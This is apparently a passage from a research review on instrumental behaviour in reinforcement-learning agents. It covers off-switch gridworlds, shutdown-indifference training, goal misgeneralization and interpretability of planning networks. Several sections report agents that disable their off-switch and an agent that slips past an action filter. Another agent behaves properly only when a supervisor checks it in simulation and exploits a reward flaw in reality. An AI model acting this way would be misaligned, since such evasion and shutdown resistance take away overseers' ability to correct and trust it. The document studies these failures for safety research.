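Suppose the agent steps onto the halting tile and the halt forces it to go "up". Q-learning lowers its estimate for "up", but it values the tile by the best action there, which is still "left". The tile's value is the same as if it never halted the agent, so the button isn't worth four extra steps. Sarsa bases the tile's value partly on the forced "up", so its estimate for stepping onto the tile falls and the detour to the button becomes attractive. Rainbow is related to Q-learning, which explains why the change to its records mattered. If it had recorded "left" each time the agent was stuck, its estimate for "left" would have fallen too.

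Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, which it may not be able to do if an operator always stops it at the same place. The off-switch must therefore sometimes fail early in training and become fully reliable only in the limit.

They also prove that an ideal agent, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it lowers expected reward. An agent that is indifferent to interruption forgoes reward. In the off-switch grid, it averages −29 when it could have had 38.

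### More algorithms, and a supervisor to fool

Leike and colleagues suspected that the result depended on whether an algorithm was on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn the value of the policy the agent is currently following, while off-policy ones such as Q-learning can learn about the best policy while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this was wrong. They split Sarsa into two on-policy versions. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, and "virtual" Sarsa uses one that the agent's own policy would have picked. They also tested evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that score well.

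They ran all four on the off-switch grid, with a slightly changed layout, and on another of Leike and colleagues' tasks. In that task, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to some gold, but most of its actions after that are random.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action available next | No | Yes |
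| Virtual Sarsa | Next action its policy would pick | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Total score of the policy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the table suggests, because individual runs switched between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate.

No algorithm solved both the off-switch task and the whisky task. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off-switch alone, but it also ignores how whisky impairs its control. Designers can solve both tasks by choosing how to record each kind of interference. If they record the whisky's effect as part of the world and the halt as a changed action, Q-learning should avoid the whisky and still ignore the halt.

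These results bear on Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The button would raise all four agents' returns equally, but two of them did not pursue it. With more experience, agents in the stalled hide-and-seek runs might have learned to lock ramps. More experience would not help Q-learning here, because its learning rule ignores the reward lost when the agent is halted.

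A third experiment added a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and the environment reverses this choice 10% of the time. In simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same behaviors earn 2 and 3. Before a real task, the supervisor checks what the agent would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

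Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality, exploited the flaw in both simulation and reality, and kept getting caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in simulation and exploit the flaw there. Evolution strategies needed far more training but found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Given the payoffs, this policy averages 2.7 points per episode, compared with 1.8 for always behaving properly.

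Behaving well in the simulation is instrumental here, because the agent gives up a point whenever it lands there but secures 3 points elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt suggest that agents that kept getting caught are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

### What pressing the button shows

The off-switch task passes the check on rewards, so pressing the button is instrumental behaviour, but it is unknown whether it is a subgoal. Each agent trained on one fixed map, so it could have learned a habitual 12-step route. Leike and colleagues do not report testing a trained A2C agent in a warehouse where the tile was harmless, to see whether it still made the detour.

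The agent does not need a concept of survival to learn the detour to the button. Being halted does not destroy the agent, but only keeps it from the goal while it loses points. The rewards and the learned behaviour would be the same if the tile were a patch of glue and the button dried the glue. The designers also put the button within a few steps of the route, where an agent moving at random would soon find it. The theorems on avoiding dead ends concern most reward functions, but this task has only one, which its designers chose to illustrate the problem.

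Real machines have off-switches too. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that a reinforcement learner gets less reward if someone cuts a trial short, so disabling the switch or blocking the operator would prolong its reward. They propose moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep earning reward.

This reply is right about the incentive. But an agent can learn the behaviour by trial and error only if someone interrupted it during training and it happened to find a way to prevent the interruption. An agent that plans with a good model of the world might work out the behaviour without that experience.

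In some cases, nobody added a button to test for this behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to get past a filter trained to block some of its actions, by finding inputs that the filter misclassified. This experiment is better evidence than the gridworld that agents can learn to get round real controls, because the designers had not supplied a way to do it.

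The halts in the grid also carry no information. In Leike and colleagues' story, they prevent collisions with other warehouse workers, but neither the workers nor the collisions appear in the grid or the reward. If each halt prevented a collision that would lose the agent C points, disabling the halts would earn it 38 − C/2 points on average, and the agent would do better to leave the button alone if C were above 134.

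Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could turn out badly, and that a more capable agent that gives weight to people's preferences would take the request into account. Leike and colleagues left the reason for the halts out of the reward because they were studying what happens when a reward omits something important.

### Training for indifference to shutdown

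More recent work tries to remove the incentive by changing the reward, but the obvious changes backfire. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, considers a similar grid in which the agent can also refuse a shutdown request. An agent penalised for refusing does best to take the detour and press the button, and one rewarded for accepting does best to trigger requests on purpose. Penalising both refusal and pressing the button would work in this grid, but nobody could list every way of blocking a request in a larger world.

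Hudson's solution scores each action by the return it would bring if the agent refused all requests, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent chooses each action by this score, ignoring later scores. In the off-switch grid, the direct route scores 42 + δ if the agent accepts requests, and the detour scores 38 + δ, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts. Hudson reports that this worked in gridworld experiments, but notes that the method does not discourage blocking a request when doing so does not reduce the return. If the button lay on the direct route, the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

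Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, instead trained agents to choose at random between a shorter and a longer life. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, had tried this with simpler agents in a single gridworld. The new agents collect coins in grids of up to five by five cells, each with a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row, and a coin of value c earns

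λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available episode lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length. The maximum reward it could collect in an episode of that length is m, and λ is 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second run has its reward multiplied by 0.95, while switching multiplies it by 1.05. After ten runs of the same length, the factors are 0.59 for repeating and 1.69 for switching. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it has to randomise instead of alternating.

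Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. "Neutrality" measures how randomly the agent chooses a length, from 0 for a fixed choice to 1 for an even split between two lengths. "Usefulness" is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
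| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. The ordinary agents' score of 0 means that their choice in each grid was nearly certain. The score is not evidence that they generally sought to delay shutdown, because an agent that never pressed the button would also score 0. The new agents' higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choices kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

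The usefulness measure does not count what the agent loses by choosing a short episode. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press the button and reach one worth 4. A perfectly neutral and useful agent averages 3, although it could always get 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the agent would average 51. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness.

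A neutral agent still presses the delay button about half the time, so it does not leave the off-switch alone. The argument for neutrality is that an agent with no preference about when it shuts down would not give up reward to change the odds. *Towards shutdownable agents*, an updated account of the work, tested this with two language models that could give up points to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score regardless of episode length, so it had learned something broader than a refusal to give up points.

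## When a means is pursued after it has stopped paying

Leike and colleagues do not report testing whether their agents would still press the button once it was useless. Other researchers have run this kind of test in other games by training an agent in levels where an unrewarded step almost always helps, then moving it, without further training, to levels where the step mostly doesn't help, to see whether it still takes the step.

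In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) look for a failure in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. They count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the agent also earns low reward in the new levels.

They also propose a formal test of whether a path looks goal-directed. It compares how probable the path would be for an agent pursuing one of many possible goals and for a simple device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. They tried the test on hand-made paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves open how low "low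 reward" has to be.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Under their definition, the agent's behaviour must amount to doing some other task well, but the network need not represent a goal internally.

### Surplus keys

Matthew Barnett suggested the best-known of these experiments in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues carried it out by adapting a maze game called Heist. The mazes contain keys and chests. When the agent walks over a key, it adds the key to its inventory. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

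The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the picture, while chests stayed shut.

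Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that agents learned it because they pick up keys more often than they open chests, and because picking up keys was correlated with reward in training. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

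The training levels barely penalized the habit. When chests are plentiful, an agent that fetches every key first loses only time, and with the discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 20 steps later lowers its value by about 2%. An agent that put keys first would have scored nearly as well as one that timed each key perfectly.

Return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. But the two kinds of maze may differ in how many chests can be opened, so this comparison doesn't show how much the surplus keys reduced return. Later work on this game uses a fairer measure, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in the same maze.

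### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built a game in which pursuing the useless resource has a more obvious downside. Monster Gridworld is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no points. The agent can carry up to ten shields, but once the monsters are gone it should leave shields alone and collect apples.

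The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes had hardly ever been in a world without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Their behaviour lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, and they did not ignore apples altogether.

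Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost the same as those trained on 200. After the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. This is the expected behavior if collecting shields was an instrumental subgoal. However, these agents had met monster-free grids in training, so they may have learned a separate habit for them, as the racing drones may have done for a crashed opponent.

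The same rewards, objects and learning algorithm therefore produced either a subgoal or a proxy goal, depending on how long the training episodes were. The rules were the same in training and testing, and the agents created the new situation themselves by destroying the monsters. This suggests that a designer can't rule out this kind of failure by keeping the environment fixed.

### A felled forest

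Tree Gridworld, another game by Shah and colleagues, has no separate test phase. One agent lives on a 10-by-10 grid with up to ten trees, learns continuously and earns 1 point for each tree it fells. When n trees are standing, and n is below ten, the chance per step that a new one appears is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With nine trees left, the chance of a new tree appearing on each step is 0.29. With one left, it is still about 0.09, so a new tree appears after about 12 steps on average. With none left, the average wait is a million steps, so leaving the last tree standing is worth far more than cutting it down.

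At first the agent was too clumsy to run out of trees, and getting better at felling them always raised its reward. It then became good enough to clear the grid, and did so in most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning from. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and eventually it felled them readily only when seven or more were standing. The agent's reward never recovered in versions where trees could not grow back on a bare grid.

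Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the same improvements served both "fell trees as fast as possible" and "fell trees sustainably" until the agent became competent. The example fits the pattern less well than the shields do, because felling is itself rewarded. The unrewarded means is leaving trees to multiply, which the agent hadn't yet learned to do. It is hard to say whether an agent that has never seen a bare grid has the wrong goal or simply doesn't know what will happen. The apple-gatherers studied by Perolat and colleagues went through a similar collapse, but each agent there also had rivals who would take whatever it left.

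### Levels that tell two goals apart

In all three games, training rarely included situations in which the wrong goal scored badly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this by calling a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than an amount C that the researcher chooses.

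Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix and optimizes the average return. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 100 is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere does as well as possible on the other 99, so even if it scores 0 on the distinguishing level, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this policy, which does badly when most levels are distinguishing.

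The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policies the network and the algorithm learn more easily. If training includes no distinguishing levels, even perfect training doesn't determine whether it happens. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this. When two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. This is close to Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals compatible with training, but it doesn't assume that each goal in the set is equally likely.

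The other theorem concerns regret, the gap between the return a policy earns on a level and the best return possible there. In this setting, an adversary picks the levels where the current policy's regret is highest. If the policy neglects the true goal, the adversary will pick distinguishing levels, where the policy can improve only by pursuing the true goal. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle have no regret on any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the policy's return is within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

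This guarantee is strong, but it holds only if the adversary can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct in them. It also weakens if the agent can see only part of its surroundings, since some regret is then unavoidable.

### How many distinguishing levels it takes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests on a 13-by-13 grid. The mostly non-distinguishing levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the mostly distinguishing ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. An episode ended when the agent had opened three chests or after 128 steps, so an agent that spent too long on keys could run out of time. The agent could see the whole maze, every remaining key and chest, and its own inventory.

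The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from none to all and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training, agents kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. To check that these agents were not simply incompetent, they also recorded how many keys the agents carried on average. Agents that scored worse carried more keys, and they still did well on levels with few keys.

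The necessary share differed between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese, which was usually in the top left corner in one game and usually on a dish in another. The table's remaining game is CoinRun, in which Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Those agents learned to run to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere, though different parts of the network had learned different proxies.

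| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun | Run to the end | 2%, the smallest share above zero that the researchers tried |

Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With even smaller shares of these levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

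### Where regret-based training helped and failed

A real adversary can't search every possible level. One method used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues stores 4,096 levels on which the agent has shown high regret and trains the agent on them. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

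In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. The results on Keys and Chests depended on how the researchers measured regret. They wrote a program that finds the best possible return in a maze by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. When they used this exact value to calculate regret, ACCEL was robust at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

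Such a program is rarely available, so they also tried replacing the best possible return with the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse on Keys and Chests than ordinary training. The adversary failed to pick out the levels with many keys, which would have corrected the agents' habit of wasting time on keys. This happened because agents seldom did well on those levels by chance. If an agent wastes time on keys at every attempt, its best return is not much higher than its average, so the estimate suggests there is little left to gain.

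When the researchers allowed edits that randomly make either keys or chests plentiful, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels, even if the original mix contained none. But someone who writes such an edit already suspects that the ratio of keys to chests matters.

A regret-based adversary discards levels on which no agent can score, because their regret is zero. Training on the levels where the agent scores lowest might seem simpler, but it doesn't filter out these impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it on Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels in most runs.

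*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) continues the work on better regret estimates. It includes a gridworld where the agent needs a key to open a door and earns reward only at the goal. Because that task has only one key, it can't show whether a better estimate would stop agents from collecting surplus keys.

### Hoarding, but not a plan

Agents that pick up more keys than there are chests, or shields when there are no monsters, are hoarding as defined earlier. Neither the traders in Fruit Market nor the foragers that could sense their own fullness did much of this.

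The behaviour is best described as a proxy goal. According to Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an event's instrumental value depends on what it leads to or is expected to lead to, so a fourth key has no instrumental value in a maze with three chests. In the 2025 version, an agent that worked backwards from opening chests would recognise this, because everything it needs to count is in view.

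The agent may instead care only about chests but overestimate how useful keys are. In training, another key nearly always meant another chest, and the network could have stored that as a fixed estimate of what a key is worth. From outside, an agent with an outdated estimate looks the same as one that values keys for themselves. Neither works out from the current maze whether a key will help, so either would count as having a proxy goal. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the network or let the agent keep learning. Further learning might correct an outdated estimate faster than it would change an agent that values keys for themselves, though nobody seems to have tested this.

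These agents show little sign of a general drive to accumulate resources. Each collected the one resource that had been useful in its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on mazes with many keys and few chests, and those agents did relatively poorly when keys were scarce. A general drive to accumulate should have helped them there. To test for such a drive, researchers would have to give a trained key-collector a new kind of object and see whether it picks it up.

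Language models can acquire a similar habit without training on such mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), one model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually help players progress in the games described in its training data.

### Why a proxy may be worse than a subgoal

A designer can remove an instrumental subgoal by making it useless, for example by leaving the chests open, but this doesn't work on an agent that pursues keys anyway. Correcting the reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the reward in Keys and Chests was already correct.

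An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can also do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent acting at random. The agent came from an existing project and, unlike Monster Gridworld, was not built to show goal misgeneralization.

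An agent that values a means even slightly for its own sake can stop pursuing the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for a small example. An agent waits in a common state for no reward, passes through an instrumental state where it loses 1 point, reaches a final state where it earns many points, and then starts waiting again. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the final state is worth 20 points. Each cycle then earns 19 points and averages 102 steps, or about 0.19 points per step.

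Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for being in the instrumental state. Going round then earns 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the mistaken reward therefore stays there forever and loses a point of true reward at each step. Marklund and colleagues expect this kind of problem when an agent can reach the rewarding end only rarely but can return to the means as often as it chooses.

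Their example concerns a wrong reward function, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that learned to value the means by training on a correct one. Keys and Chests mostly avoids the problem because the keys run out, and the agent can then only open chests. The exceptions are the agents that chased the keys in their own inventory display, which did not run out, and never went back to the chests.

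The means on Bostrom's list could be especially likely to turn into proxies. If staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any task, they will hurt in very few training levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, nearly every level is non-distinguishing for them, so the first theorem allows an agent to value them for their own sake with almost no loss of performance in training. This is only an inference from the theorem, since the keys, shields and corners in these experiments were useful because of how one game worked, not because they would help with most goals.

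An agent that collects keys by habit is a fairly limited threat. It learned the habit in training, and enough levels that distinguish collecting keys from the intended goal will remove it. Training can't remove a true instrumental subgoal this way, because the reward reinforces the means wherever it really helps. A capable planner might also find such means in situations it has never met. Proxies like the key habit are therefore the greater worry mainly where designers can't think of the levels that would expose them. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate everything that stays fixed during training, and give the example of an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before a pandemic.

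### The level mix as a design choice

These results depend partly on the designers' choices. They chose the ratio of keys to chests, and the proxy faded when they changed that ratio in one level out of ten. In Monster Gridworld, they chose to stop training episodes before the monsters had gone. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so these cases provide little information on how likely it is in practice.

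Smaller choices, such as how the maze is encoded, also matter. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of layers, each showing where one kind of object is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical layers and the cheese one, to encourage agents to navigate by the dish. When they gave the dish only one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

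A change in the visual details may also change which proxy an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026) also used mazes and a similar type of network in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, but they found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

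Their study is the most systematic so far. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some on one object and others on two in succession, and then tested which object each agent chose in 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, calculated from some of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Agents trained in two stages kept some of their attraction to features they had learned to seek in the first stage, even after the second rewarded something else.

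That persistence is less surprising than it may sound, because in this part of the study the second-stage mazes contained only the new object. A preference for the old one never reduced the agent's reward, so these levels too were non-distinguishing. Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

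If this carries over to other games, designers could estimate which proxies a sequence of training levels will produce before they run it. The evidence so far covers one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence. None of the objects was a means to any other, so the model has not yet been tested on predicting when an agent will come to value a means such as a key.

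## What has been found inside the networks

Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would choose, but they couldn't tell how its network made the choice. Further behavioural tests can't fully answer that question. Even a hider that stopped locking ramps when there were no seekers might only be following a fixed rule that also covers that situation. Each new test rules out some fixed rules, but more complicated ones still fit the results.

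A failed test is also ambiguous, because a hider that locks a ramp in an empty room may wrongly expect seekers to turn up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof that such mismatches between an agent's internal model and its environment limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals from its behaviour.

Researchers therefore also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an observation to an action. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that is trained to predict some quantity from the activations while the network stays frozen. The classifier that predicted object counts from the memory of hide-and-seek agents was a probe. Probes show what information the activations contain. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers run interventions, in which they change the activations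 and observe what the agent does.

### When one thing is for the sake of another

Both tools need a definition of what to look for. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if the same outcome were guaranteed under it. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

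For a hider, the outcome might be that seekers cannot reach the ramp, and the other action might be to ignore the ramp and start building at once. Suppose the hider averages 100 points if it locks the ramp and 20 if it ignores it, because seekers then use the ramp to climb in. The experimenter now walls the ramp off from the seekers, whatever the hider does. If ignoring the ramp now brings 105 points, because the hider saves time, the hider locked it to keep it from the seekers. If ignoring it brings only 60, the hider must have had a further reason to lock it, perhaps because the ramp also served as part of the fort's wall.

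In symbols, the agent follows policy π, and the experimenter compares it with an alternative π′:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

U is the total reward and Y is the set of outcomes in question. Y must contain only necessary outcomes, which excludes side effects. If there are two ramps and the alternative is to ignore both, Y has to include the outcomes for both, because guaranteeing one is not enough. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in the random situations where they gave the agent a reason to act. If a ramp starts the episode sealed in a room, the hider therefore gets no credit for keeping it from anyone.

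These expectations depend on the agent's beliefs, which are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every such change to its environment and adapts only to gain reward. Few trained game-playing agents come close to that. The result also depends on how the experimenter describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the ramp is locked", even a hider that simply locks every unlocked ramp it sees will pass the test, because it does nothing to a ramp that is already locked. A better test is to wall off an unlocked ramp and check whether the hider still tries to lock it.

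The behavioural version can also give wrong results. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence presumably just made the request look more dangerous, but a naive reading of this change is that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent is model-free, meaning that, unlike PlaNet, it has no separate part for predicting what its actions will do. Its network has three layers with memory, each storing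 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track two things for each square: the direction it will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. The labels describe future moves, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. Even so, probes given only the network's 32 activations for one square predicted both labels far better than probes given the raw board.

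These predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

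To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

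| What the researchers redirected | Patterns | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly well in some cases, and their success varied widely from pattern to pattern, so merely disturbing the short route is sometimes enough. But disturbance alone can hardly explain the result for boxes in the third layer.

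This is the clearest case so far of a trained agent that represents intermediate steps in advance and acts on them. The agent also adjusted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, which is consistent with pursuing a subgoal by different routes. But the steps are box positions in a single puzzle, so they are not general-purpose.

The network's design probably helped, because a memory laid out like the board and several passes before each move suit this kind of search. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more conventional network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

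Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the inner workings of a similar Sokoban network and could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 memory channels (grids with one number per square), 59 held parts of the plan. For example, one channel might be active wherever a box is going to move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the plan channels mattered more even when the same number were erased.

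Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action by editing the channels directly. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes had given weight to some channels that correlated with the plan but did not contribute to it.

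The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in this game and prefers short routes, but its plan channels contain no measure of a route's length. The preference is a by-product of the network's search, which extends all candidate routes a few squares at a time, so a shorter route usually connects to the target first. The researchers exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They note that what it learned to value differs harmlessly from the training reward. The plan and the search are well documented, and similar structures appeared in four other networks they trained separately. The only goal anyone has found in these networks is to get boxes onto targets.

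### A mouse with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of the simulated mouse that Turner used as an example against random draws of goals. The mouse had been trained with cheese near the top right corner. They placed cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes and recorded whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork where the mouse had to choose, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse therefore seems to have both goals, and which one it pursues depends partly on the maze.

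About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have other cheese-tracking parts that they did not find.

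The designers rewarded cheese, so these channels represent a final goal. The same method could be tried on an agent that collects surplus keys. If editing one set of activations stopped it from pursuing keys while it still headed for chests, that would suggest it pursues keys separately from chests. It would not show whether the agent values keys for their own sake or only overestimates their usefulness.

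### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses both to look ahead. Its designers rewarded it only for the results of games, so if it learned to value pieces, it did so as a means to winning.

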